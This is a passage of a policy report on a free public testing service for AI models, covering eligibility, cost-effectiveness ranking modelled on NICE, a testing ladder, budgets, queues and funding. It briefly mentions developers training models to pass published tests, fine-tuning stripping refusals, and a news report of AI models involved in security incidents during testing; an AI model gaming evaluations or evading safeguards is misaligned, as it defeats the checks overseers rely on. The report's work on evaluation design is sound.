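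**Firms that modify an open-weight model.** A company that trains an open-weight model further on its own data can accidentally weaken the model's safeguards. It should qualify for free testing if it releases the result, but the testers should repeat only the tests whose outcome could have changed. If fifty firms adapt the same Chinese model, the service can test the original once and then run a much shorter check on each version. The amount of extra training is a bad guide to the danger, because removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the threshold in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Under those guidelines, a firm normally counts as the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than a third of the original's training computation.

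What a university releases should matter more than its academic status. Most academic models are small, and free testing software and some advice would be enough for them. A specialised biology model could be an exception, because it might help design dangerous organisms even though it cannot hold a conversation. Academics who study models without releasing any need the software but have no models to submit for testing.

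If submissions were unlimited, a developer might send twenty versions of a model and release whichever one passed. That would waste the testers' time and gradually reveal the test questions. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the NHS, limits repeat submissions. It does not routinely reconsider treatments it has rejected, but a company can ask for a new appraisal if it has significant new evidence that is likely to change the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors look again after events such as a new release or a serious incident. A testing service could combine the two ideas and offer a free retest, with new questions each time, after a major release, a serious incident or a documented repair.

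### How the NHS decides what to buy

Once a service has decided whom to serve, it has to decide what they receive. NICE measures the benefit of a medicine in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which combine the length of life gained with its quality. One year in full health is one QALY, and so are two years at half of full quality. NICE's committees then compare the new medicine with current treatment:

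cost per QALY gained = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

Suppose a medicine costs £12,000 more per patient than the current treatment and adds 0.4 QALYs. Its cost per QALY is £12,000 ÷ 0.4, or £30,000. NICE's standard threshold rose in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that under the old range, a medicine had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY to be a straightforward recommendation. Between £20,000 and £30,000, committees also considered factors such as the uncertainty of the evidence and how innovative the drug was. Above £30,000, a medicine did not count as cost-effective. This medicine would have been at the very top of the old range and is in the middle of the new one.

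NICE can use a higher threshold in special cases. For ultra-rare diseases the threshold is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because it is hard to develop medicines and collect evidence for very few patients. NICE recommends 91 percent of the treatments it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the new threshold to add three to five.

The threshold is supposed to reflect what the NHS gives up by paying for something new. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that it doesn't. They cite estimates that the NHS can produce an extra QALY elsewhere for about £13,000. At that rate, the £12,000 for the imaginary medicine would have bought about 0.92 QALYs in other care, so patients as a whole lose about half a QALY when one of them gets the medicine. They also object that the government raised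 the threshold under pressure from the United States and drug companies, without evidence that the NHS had become less productive.

The editorial is arguing a case, but its reasoning about displaced care applies directly to AI testing. A worthwhile test can still be a mistake if the same testers could have prevented more harm elsewhere. A testing service would also lack an accepted unit for measuring harm from AI, a problem NICE does not have. There is no obvious way to add together the losses from a bank fraud, a suicide and a cyberattack on a hospital.

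### Which tests need a public body

Private contractors can run tests that the public pays for. Most British family doctors, for example, have worked for the NHS as independent contractors since 1948. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine regimes for auditing risky industries to work out which AI tests governments should run themselves. It concentrated on the United States but also covered the European rules for large online platforms, with other cases including aircraft safety, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants.

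Their decision procedure has three steps.

1. Judge how critical the audit is. An audit is critical if the possible harm to outsiders is large, the risks are poorly understood, the developer's claims are expensive to check, or the information involved is sensitive. Critical audits need an independent auditor, either a public body or one that a public body appoints.
2. Consider efficiency. If there are a great many audits and they don't involve sensitive information, private firms can do them faster and in greater numbers.
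3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence, resources, skills and access fit the answers.

In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the audits and help to collect the evidence, because a failure could be catastrophic, the information is restricted and the industry has few firms. By contrast, private auditors do most of the work for radio devices, because there are too many kinds for officials to test each one and a faulty device does relatively little damage.

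When the risks are critical, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in white-box tests and in "gray-box" tests, where testers see some of an AI model's workings. They think private firms under public supervision could handle most black-box tests and audits of a company's management and security. They also estimate that public bodies may need hundreds of staff.

Stein and colleagues describe how governments arrange audits in nine cases, but they acknowledge that they did not measure how well the arrangements work. They assume that an arrangement suited to its industry will tend to be effective. Some of their measurements are also rough. They judged how well an industry's risks are understood partly by the length of its technical standards, and public concern by the number of news results on Google.

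They thought that public bodies might manage a large role in AI testing because only a few companies can afford to build advanced models. But a universal service would be open to every start-up and university, so there would be many more tests. By their reasoning, private contractors should then run the routine tests at public expense, leaving public staff free for the sensitive work.

### A ladder of coverage

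These arguments suggest a service with four levels of testing. Every developer would have the same right to the higher levels, but only some models would need them.

| Level | Which models | What happens | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free software | Any model, anywhere | The developer runs published tests | The developer, with advice if it needs it |
| Automated tests | Every eligible model, at each major release | The service sends the model a standard set of tasks, some of them secret | Private contractors or public staff |
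| Expert adversarial testing | Models that score above a published threshold | Specialists spend weeks trying to draw out dangerous abilities and defeat safeguards | Public staff and specialists they appoint |
| White-box work | Models that could do the most serious harm | Testers examine the model's internal workings | Public staff |

The free level largely exists. AISI released a testing program called Inspect in May 2024 and lets anyone use or alter it. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a method of scoring the answers. The procedure can be a single question, or it can let the model use a command line and try several times. Inspect can run the code a model writes in an isolated computing environment, so that it cannot damage the tester's machines. The hacking test described earlier, with its fifty practice machines, could be packaged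 as an Inspect test. A university group could then test its own model with the same test a government uses and compare the scores.

Stein and colleagues recommend that government institutes support other testers with common tools such as Inspect. Developers still bear a small cost, because running a large test uses computing power and someone has to interpret the results. A developer can also hide a bad result or, as with any published test, train its model to pass. The automated level therefore needs an outside operator and secret tasks.

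An automated test may underrate a dangerous model and leave it below the threshold for expert testing, so the experts who could have discovered the mistake would never see it. The service could check for this by also sending the experts a small random sample of low-scoring models. If the experts kept finding dangerous abilities in the sample, the automated test would need replacing.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They think the most advanced developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and look at the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so a service could fund research into them but not offer them.

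The assurance levels do not match the testing ladder exactly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware, its decision-making and the systems it uses only internally, and testing one model would reveal none of these. A model could go through white-box testing even if its developer's security was so poor that the model would be easy to steal. Free self-testing provides no outside assurance, however good the software is. Expert testing of a model would contribute to an AAL-1 audit, but to offer AAL-2, a service would also have to examine the company.

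### Ranking tests by the harm they avoid

With a limited budget, the service could rank tests by the expected harm each avoids per pound spent, roughly as NICE ranks medicines. The expected harm avoided is the chance that the test finds a serious new fault, multiplied by the chance that the developer fixes it, multiplied by the harm the repair would prevent. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Cost | Finds a new fault | Developer fixes it | Harm a repair prevents | Expected harm avoided | Per pound spent |
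|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hacking test of a frontier model | £300,000 | 30% | 80% | £20 million | £4.8 million | £16.00 |
| Automated test of a start-up's chat model | £2,000 | 20% | 50% | £100,000 | £10,000 | £5.00 |
| White-box study of a mid-sized model | £500,000 | 10% | 60% | £15 million | £900,000 | £1.80 |

The expert test ranks first even though it costs 150 times as much as the automated one. But if there is a 75 percent chance that the frontier laboratory would have bought an equally good test itself, the public test adds only a quarter of the expected benefit. That is £1.2 million, or £4 for each pound spent, which ranks it below the start-up's automated test. The case for spending public money on rich developers therefore depends heavily on whether public testers can offer something those developers cannot buy, such as government knowledge of real attackers.

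Ranking matters less when the budget covers everything near the top. With £700,000 and 200 start-ups, the service could afford the expert test and all 200 automated tests however it ranked them, but it would have nothing left for the white-box study.

The harm column is the weakest part of the calculation. If the fault in the frontier model also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing £1 trillion, the expected harm would rise by £100 million, and the expert test would be worth £96 for each pound spent. Nobody can estimate such a small probability well. The service could publish its guesses and show how changing them affects the ranking, so that outsiders can challenge them.

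The service could also set aside a fixed part of its budget for tests of unusual dangers, much as NICE has a special threshold for ultra-rare diseases. These tests will tend to look like poor value because there is little evidence about how often they find anything. Funding them would let the service learn whether they deserve their low ranking.

### How existing schemes choose

The American government selects models by how well they can hack. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and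 can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The scheme is formally voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

Selecting by capability has some advantages over a means test. It would cover a small company with a dangerous model but not a rich company with a harmless one. However, the rule could miss a model that is dangerous in biology without being good at hacking. The rule is also secret, so small developers cannot work out in advance whether it applies to them, whereas a company applying to NICE can do the arithmetic before it submits anything.

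The details of the voluntary scheme are secret too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House finished its framework by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the government to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions. The NSA may want access to more models than the threshold implies. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not reveal which companies were taking part.

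The voluntary scheme may not be very voluntary for the companies it covers. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center, an advocacy group critical of the administration, concludes that companies now need permission in practice. Conner also wrote this article, so the two pieces are one person's assessment. The events are still a warning for a free testing service, because small developers may not come forward if asking for a test could lead to a ban.

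Some of the secrecy is avoidable. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the dangerous test material classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. The ladder's automated level could serve as that screen.

The European Union explicitly favors small firms. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under official supervision before selling it. Access is free for small and medium-sized firms, apart from exceptional costs, and those with a registered office or branch in the Union get priority. A company that follows the officials' guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act and can use the report it receives at the end as evidence that it complied.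 The original deadline for each country to have a sandbox was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an EU-level sandbox and extending some small-firm privileges to somewhat larger companies.

A sandbox mostly helps a company understand and follow the law. That is useful to a start-up with no lawyers, but it is different from having specialists attack a model to find out what it can do. The European Union's definition of a small or medium-sized firm also shows how a means test can go wrong. A firm qualifies if it has fewer than 250 staff and either its annual turnover or its balance sheet is below a set limit. An AI laboratory with fifty employees, a billion euros from investors and no sales could get free access, while a struggling software company with 300 employees could not.

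Singapore started with free tools. Its government released AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022, and Project Moonshot, which tests large language models and applications built on them, in 2024. Both are open to anyone, regardless of size or nationality. In 2025 a government-backed pilot paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and Singapore then opened a similar, continuing sandbox. The participants included banks and hospitals, which wanted to know whether a particular application worked safely in their own setting. Matching them with private testers avoids the need to build a large public laboratory, but it requires enough competent testing firms to meet demand.

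## Estimating demand, staff and waiting times

Nobody knows how many developers would use a free testing service. A large American experiment and the first years of the NHS provide some evidence of how people respond when health care becomes free. That evidence and recent prices for AI tests are enough to estimate a rough budget.

### What free care does to demand

In the 1970s the American research organisation RAND ran an experiment to find out how much more care people use when it is free. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) reports that RAND recruited 2,750 families at six sites and assigned each one at random to an insurance plan for three to five years. One plan gave free care. On three others, the family paid 25, 50 or 95 percent of each bill until its payments for the year reached $1,000 or a set share of its income (5, 10 or 15 percent), whichever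 was lower. A fifth group received free care from a non-profit cooperative.

Families who paid 25 percent of their bills used 20 percent less care, measured by total cost, than families with free care. Those who paid 95 percent used about 30 percent less. Both groups saved mostly by not going to the doctor. Once patients had started treatment, the charge made only a modest difference to its total cost.

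Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2012), in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, reanalysed the data and found a larger difference of 39 percent between free care and the 95 percent plan, but they also found two reasons to doubt its exact size. First, 88 percent of people offered free care completed the experiment, compared with 63 percent of those offered the 95 percent plan, and families who expected large bills had the most reason to refuse a plan with high charges. Second, people on the 95 percent plan failed to claim for 12 percent of their outpatient spending, compared with 4 percent for people with free care, so their use of care looked lower than it was. Under pessimistic assumptions about both problems, most versions of the analysis still show that charges reduced total spending, but perhaps by much less.

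Economists often reduce the experiment to one number, a price elasticity of −0.2, which means that a 10 percent rise in price cuts spending by 2 percent. Aron-Dine and colleagues warn against treating it as a constant, since the price each family faced changed during the year as it approached its limit. The number would also be of little use for AI testing, because it describes people who mostly saw doctors already. A start-up that bought no tests last year has no spending to which a percentage change could apply.

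Charges reduced the use of highly effective treatments and of treatments that rarely work by about a third each. In a given year, 28 percent of adults with free care received highly effective treatment for an acute illness, compared with 19 percent of those who faced charges. For treatments that rarely work, the figures were 11 and 7 percent. If developers behave similarly, a small fee meant to discourage pointless submissions would also discourage valuable ones. Companies may be better than families at judging what is worth paying for, but a start-up that does not know which dangers apply to its model would find this about as hard as a patient does.

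People with free care used more of it but were, on average, no healthier at the end. But the poorest and sickest 6 percent did better with free care on 4 of the 30 conditions that RAND measured. Their blood pressure improved enough to imply about 10 percent fewer deaths among those with hypertension. By analogy, free testing might do little for laboratories that already test heavily and much more for developers with serious problems and no money.

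### The first years of the NHS

The opening of the NHS is a closer parallel than the RAND experiment, because it gave many people access to care they had previously gone without. Cutler (2003), in *Dangerous Yardstick*, calculates that spending exceeded the official estimate by 39 percent in the first financial year and 27.5 percent in the second. In February 1949 a junior health minister asked Parliament for another £52.8 million. According to the press report *Over £52 Millions for British Health Services*, the minister said it had been impossible to tell how much the public would use the scheme.

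Cutler traces the errors to wartime estimates. For eye care, officials started with the pre-war insurance scheme, which covered 11.8 million people and cost £630,000 a year, and scaled it up to a population of 46 million. They assumed the newly covered would seek care no more often than insured workers had. But many people had been buying glasses from Woolworth's or a market stall, and now they could replace them with proper ones. The wartime estimate was £1 million a year, but the cost in the first year ran at an annual rate of £19.9 million.

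The forecast for dentistry was wrong for a different reason. Officials first expected a fifth of adults to use the service each year, at a public cost of £20 million. They then halved the estimate, probably because they planned to concentrate on mothers and children. A later committee recommended treating everybody, so the lower estimate no longer had any basis, and spending was £29 million a year.

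For medicines, officials' main error was in estimating the price. Cutler's reconstruction suggests that patients received about a quarter more prescriptions than officials would have expected, but the average cost of a prescription was four times its pre-war level.

In 1953 the government appointed a committee under the economist Claude Guillebaud to investigate the cost of the National Health Service. *The Guillebaud Report* (1956) found that the net cost in England and Wales had risen from £371.5 million in 1949–50 to £430.5 million in 1953–54, but had fallen from 3¾ to 3¼ percent of national product. Adjusted for inflation, the rise was only £11 million, and the cost per person had hardly changed. Demand for dentistry was falling before the government introduced charges, because dentists had cleared most of the backlog of untreated teeth.

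These figures do not show that free care limits its own cost, because the government had brought in charges, had cut dentists' pay, and was investing in hospital buildings at about a third of the pre-war rate. The Guillebaud Committee itself called the idea of a self-limiting service "an illusion", since new treatments and rising expectations would keep adding to demand. It concluded that there was no objective standard of an "adequate" service, and that the government had to decide how much to spend.

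A testing service could repeat all three forecasting mistakes. It could assume that small developers will want as few tests as they buy now, widen its coverage without revising the budget, and overlook a rise in the price of each test. It should also expect a backlog in its first year, when developers bring in models that are already on sale.

### What the tests cost

The price of an automated test depends mainly on whether the model answers questions or works as an agent, taking many steps to complete a task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) made 21,730 attempts with 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. They cut the time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once.

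More recent figures are similar. *Video2World* (2026), an October benchmark of 222 tasks, reports that testing nine agents cost about $9,700 in computing. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 cost about $14 per task, or $3,100 each for the whole set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $6 per task and had the second-highest score, so a more expensive run does not necessarily score higher. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports costs from several hundred dollars for one pass through a common software benchmark to more than $2,200 for another.

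Testing an agent once is often not enough. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a benchmark on which performance fell from 60 percent on a single attempt to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight. Repeating Kapoor and Stroebl's exercise eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Researchers have cut the computing needed for ordinary question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order, but for agents the saving is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Safety testers should be wary of even these shortcuts, because one that preserves the ranking could miss a rare but dangerous failure.

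These benchmarks mostly measure ability at tasks such as programming and using websites. Running a hacking test should cost a similar amount, but someone also has to write the test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that two biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create. A public service could spread such costs over every model it tests, though benchmarks soon become too easy for models and need replacing.

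The same METR article describes a human trial that cost $1.9 million. The organisers, working with the research group Active Site, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet. The participants spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group did not do significantly better at completing all three core tasks, although AI seemed to help with individual steps. The result surprised many experts because AI had already outscored virologists on written tests.

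The trial took four people more than a year to organise, and METR considers skilled organisers a tighter constraint than money. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is comparatively cheap. A trial of whether AI helps novices break into computers would still need participants, training and supervision, but not a biology laboratory, so the cost of the biology trial is only a rough guide to what it would cost.

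Prices for expert adversarial testing rarely become public, but they can be estimated from staff numbers. Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists from AI laboratories, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people it takes to test one model. The specialists estimated that standard benchmarks take one to three people for a week. In early 2024, they expected that within one to three years, expert adversarial testing would take 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks proved serious. At the salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 that Stein and colleagues list for AI engineers, pay alone would come to between $125,000 and $1.5 million per test.

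That range is very wide, even though each specialist was supposed to give limits that would contain the true figure 80 percent of the time. Stein and colleagues also assume that a single threat needs up to a dozen auditors, so a team of 100 would presumably examine many threats at once.

### How many staff a public body needs

Stein and colleagues also estimated the total staff of a public testing body by looking at other American regulators. They divided the number of people who audit each industry by that industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for American revenue from advanced AI in 2024.

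| Area | Audit staff | Revenue used | Staff per $1 billion | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.6 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | $161 billion | 0.2 | Under 30 |

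They judged that advanced AI was most like the areas with severe risks and few companies, and concluded that a country such as the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. They call this a first, simplistic estimate, and note that an industry's size does not necessarily determine how many audits it needs.

The method's results depend heavily on which revenue figure is used. The nuclear row counts what plants spend on cybersecurity rather than what they earn from electricity, a much larger sum that would make the staffing ratio tiny. The row's arithmetic also looks wrong, since 36 staff and $0.36 billion give a ratio of 100, not 66.7. Many of the staff counts are based on guesses too, such as dividing an office's employees equally among its listed duties.

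The $25 billion revenue figure is out of date, and the staff estimate rises in proportion to revenue. At an illustrative $100 billion, the medical-device ratio would imply about 650 staff and the aircraft ratio about 2,900. But the number of releases is a better basis for a budget than revenue, because AI companies can earn four times as much by selling the same models to more people, without creating four times as many models to test.

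### A worked budget

The budget below uses the ladder of tests described earlier. It assumes that one release in 20 needs expert adversarial testing and one in 100 needs white-box work. The numbers of developers and releases are guesses, chosen to show a range.

An automated test costs $10,000 in the low case, half for computing and half for a week of one person's time. In the high case it costs $50,000, which pays for about eight repetitions and three people. Expert and white-box tests take a month, with ten people in the low case and 100 in the high case, following the survey by Stein and colleagues. A person's time costs $20,000 a month, including pay, pensions, offices and security.

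| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using the service | 100 | 500 |
| Major releases per developer each year | 2 | 4 |
| Automated tests | 200, costing $2.0 million | 2,000, costing $100 million |
| Expert adversarial tests | 10, costing $2.0 million | 100, costing $200 million |
| White-box studies | 2, costing $0.4 million | 20, costing $40 million |
| Human trials | 1, costing $1.9 million | 4, costing $7.6 million |
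| Advice and management | 10 staff, costing $2.4 million | 50 staff, costing $12 million |
| Total per year | $8.7 million | $360 million |
| Staff | About 28 | About 1,190 |

The high case costs about 41 times as much as the low one, mainly because it assumes more developers and larger expert teams. With 100 developers instead of 500, the high case would cost about $88 million instead of $360 million. With 500 developers but teams of ten, it would cost about $144 million and need about 290 staff instead of 1,190. A pilot could improve both guesses by recording how many developers apply and how many people an expert test takes.

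The first year would cost more than later ones. If every developer also submitted one model already on sale, the cost would rise by about a quarter in either case. A government could spread this work over several years, starting with the most capable older models.

The RAND finding about first visits suggests that a testing service could control its budget most easily after a developer has applied. The service would have little control over how many developers applied, but its staff would decide which models went on to expensive tests. Open access to the automated tests would cost $2 million in the low case, less than a quarter of the total.

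### Why queues form

The low case leaves no spare capacity, which the totals don't show. Its ten expert tests and two white-box studies each occupy a ten-person team for a month, so a single team would be busy all year and the queue would grow endlessly.

A testing team can have idle time and still keep developers waiting, because idle time cannot be saved for later. Suppose a team tests one model at a time and takes three weeks over each. It receives nothing in January, then three models on 1 February. The first developer does not wait, the second waits three weeks and the third waits six. The average wait is three weeks, even though the team was idle for all of January.

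In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one team serves customers in order, submissions arrive at random and the length of the tests varies widely. If the team is busy for a share *u* of the time, then:

average wait = *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) × average length of a test

| Share of time the team is busy | Average wait, in test lengths | Average wait for a three-week test |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | ⅓ | 1 week |
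| 50% | 1 | 3 weeks |
| 80% | 4 | 12 weeks |
| 90% | 9 | 27 weeks |
| 95% | 19 | 57 weeks |

A team that can do 16 three-week tests a year is busy 80 percent of the time with about 13 submissions and 95 percent of the time with about 15. Two or three extra models a year would therefore raise the average wait from 12 weeks to more than a year. These are long-run averages, and a new service would take many years to reach the longest waits. In practice, developers would also give up and release their models untested, which would shorten the queue but not improve safety.

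Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, according to METR. A three-week test barely fits into that time even without a queue. With a 12-week wait, the result would arrive 15 weeks after submission, when the developer might already have replaced the model. To keep the average wait to one week, a single team would have to be idle three-quarters of the time.

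There are cheaper ways to shorten waits than keeping staff idle so much of the time. If every test took exactly the same time, the average wait would halve. Developers could book a place months ahead, as patients do for planned surgery, although training often finishes late and a missed appointment wastes the team's time. Teams can also share a queue. With a second ten-person team in the low case, the average wait for a month-long test would be about ten days. The second team would cost another $2.4 million a year, and each team would be busy half the time.

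Automated tests can largely avoid delays when many models arrive at once, because the service can rent more computers. Human trials take too long to fit into a release schedule. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the faster tests are accurate. This works only if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, so it doesn't help with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

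### Deciding who goes first

When a free service has a queue, something other than price decides who waits. Suppose an expert team has one testing slot left this month and three developers want it. A start-up with an ordinary chat model applied first. A university group has a biology model that could help people make dangerous organisms, but it has not prepared the model for testing. A large laboratory has a strong hacking model, complete documentation and engineers ready to fix any faults.

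If places are given in order of arrival, the start-up gets this one. The rule is simple and leaves officials little room for favouritism, but it takes no account of danger and rewards developers who book early. Ranking by risk would probably give the place to the university group, if the automated test has measured the danger correctly. But if dangerous models keep arriving, the start-up might never get a place. A guaranteed maximum wait would prevent this, though it would sometimes delay a more urgent test.

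Choosing the developer who is most ready avoids wasting an expert team's month on a model that will not run, and it favours the laboratory. Choosing the developer most able to benefit also favours the laboratory, because testing prevents harm only if someone repairs the faults it finds. Both rules are sensible, but they penalise the developers who most need help.

A reasonable compromise is to rank by risk and use readiness only to decide the date. The laboratory would take this month's place so that the team was not idle. The university group would get the next place, and the service would send an engineer to prepare its model. When it judges ability to benefit, the service should count the repairs a developer could make with public help. Otherwise, a shortage of engineers would become a reason to withhold the test as well.

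### The inverse care law

A free service can still favour people who have less need of it. Julian Tudor Hart, a family doctor in a Welsh mining village, argued in 1971 that good medical care tends to be least available where people need it most, which he called the inverse care law. He mainly blamed market forces and thought the effect was weaker where the state provided care, so his argument supports free services but also implies that removing the price is not enough.

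According to *NHS reference costs*, a history of how the service measured its spending, hospital and regional NHS budgets in 1948 were higher in richer areas, and the gap widened in later budgets. A formula introduced in 1971 took account of population, existing beds and cases. Places that already had more hospitals treated more patients, so the formula tended to preserve their advantage. In 1977 the government replaced it with one based on death rates and disease, which reduced the gap.

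This evidence covers how money was divided among regions, so it does not show whether equally sick people received different care. Some hospitals in rich areas may also have treated patients from elsewhere. Still, the history shows that a free service can distribute its resources badly for decades.

In AI testing, the equivalent of a rich area is a laboratory with a large evaluation team. Suppose the service can do 20 expert tests a year and five large laboratories each release four models. Their staff know the application rules, book early and have every document ready, so they could fill all 20 places without doing anything improper. A four-person start-up might not hear about the service until the places were gone. If officials planned the next year's places from that year's submissions, they would repeat the mistake of the 1971 formula.

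The service could reserve some places for first-time applicants, look for dangerous models whose developers have not applied, and help small teams with the paperwork. To check whether it treats small developers fairly, it should compare equally dangerous models and see whether those from small developers wait longer or get shallower tests. It should not aim for equal numbers of tests for small and large developers. If the large laboratories have 15 of the 20 most dangerous models, for example, they should get most of the places.

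## Raising the money

If developers pay nothing for their tests, someone else must pay between $8.7 million and $360 million a year, based on the estimates above. Countries with universal health care have raised far larger sums in several ways, and their choice of funding method has affected how stable the service was and who had a say in it.

### How three countries pay for health care

Britain pays for the NHS mainly from general taxation. In the early years taxes met nearly nine-tenths of the cost, and a transfer from the National Insurance Fund met just under a tenth. In 1957 Parliament created a separate NHS contribution, collected along with National Insurance. The early contributions were flat-rate, so a labourer paid as much each week as a bank manager. Funding the whole service this way would have seriously burdened poor workers. More recently, National Insurance has supplied roughly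 a fifth of the money and patients' charges about 1 percent.

German workers and employers fund health insurance through payroll contributions, which they have mostly split equally since about 1950. The standard rate is now 14.6 percent of wages up to a ceiling, and each insurance fund adds its own supplement. The federal government also contributes €14.5 billion a year from taxes, partly to cover benefits such as free insurance for children. Payroll money belongs to the insurance funds, which protects it from other ministries, but the amount falls when unemployment rises.

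In Canada, the provinces run public health insurance, and the federal government pays part of the cost if they meet certain conditions. Under laws passed in 1957 and 1966, it paid about half of what the provinces spent on insured hospital care and doctors' services. In 1977 it switched to block transfers, which did not rise automatically with provincial spending. The Canada Health Act of 1984 then set five conditions, including universal coverage, and required the federal government to deduct from a province's transfer a dollar for every dollar that the province allowed doctors or hospitals to charge patients for insured care. Over the next three years, the government withheld about C$245 million. The provinces ended the charges and got the money back.

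Governments that wanted a shared testing service could copy the Canadian arrangement. A common fund could pay part of each national institute's costs, on condition that the institute tested small developers' models for free. The condition would work only if the fund paid a large enough share that losing it would noticeably reduce the institute's budget.

### How charges entered the NHS

The NHS began charging for dentures and spectacles less than three years after it opened. The Labour chancellor, Hugh Gaitskell, needed money to rearm during the Korean War. In his Budget of April 1951, he proposed that patients pay about half the cost of both, which he expected to save £13 million in the first year. Aneurin Bevan, the minister who had set up the NHS, resigned from the government in protest. Children's spectacles stayed free, and people on National Assistance, the means-tested benefit of the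 time, could get help with the charges.

In June 1952 a Conservative government introduced a charge of one shilling for each prescription form. Labour had given ministers the power to do this in 1949 but had not used it. People on National Assistance could reclaim the shilling, as could war pensioners being treated for their injuries, and hospital in-patients paid nothing. Labour abolished the charge in 1965 and brought it back in 1968 with wider exemptions, which included children, older people, expectant and nursing mothers and people with certain long-term illnesses. In England, the exemptions now cover about nine in ten items that pharmacists dispense.

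Ministers introduced these charges mainly because they were short of money, and a testing service that relied on the annual budget could start charging for the same reason. A treasury might begin with a modest fee for retests, which would deter some valuable ones if developers behaved like the families in the RAND experiment. Writing free access into law would give limited protection, since Parliament could override it with a new Act, as it did in 1951.

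### Four sources of money for AI testing

The table compares the four main options. The judgements are inferences from the health service and from the two American precedents described below.

| Source | Stability | Fairness to small developers | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Depends on each year's budget | Good, since they pay only their ordinary taxes | Ministers and legislators |
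| Industry levy | Good if the law sets it and the total follows the service's costs | Good if the charge rises with size | The largest developers, through lobbying over the rate |
| User fees | Income falls when developers submit fewer models | Poor without waivers | Developers that submit the most models |
| Philanthropy | Depends on a few donors | Good if donors choose to help them | Donors |

### General taxation and the present budgets

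Both existing institutes depend on taxes. Reports in January 2026 put AISI's budget at £66 million a year. In October the British government announced an additional £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no annual breakdown, but if the money were spread over four years, for example, it would come to £30 million a year.

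Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the new sum as $161 million. At that exchange rate, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, so the low-case testing service would cost about a tenth of AISI's existing budget. The article also reports that worries about AI safety had grown after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing. Funding that follows such incidents is welcome, but it may not last once the public has forgotten them.

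The American centre has had much less. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the instructions from Congress for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. NIST, the centre's parent agency, had to spend at least $55 million on AI research, and "up to" $10 million was for the centre, with no minimum. The full $10 million would cover the low-case service but leave almost nothing for the centre's other work.

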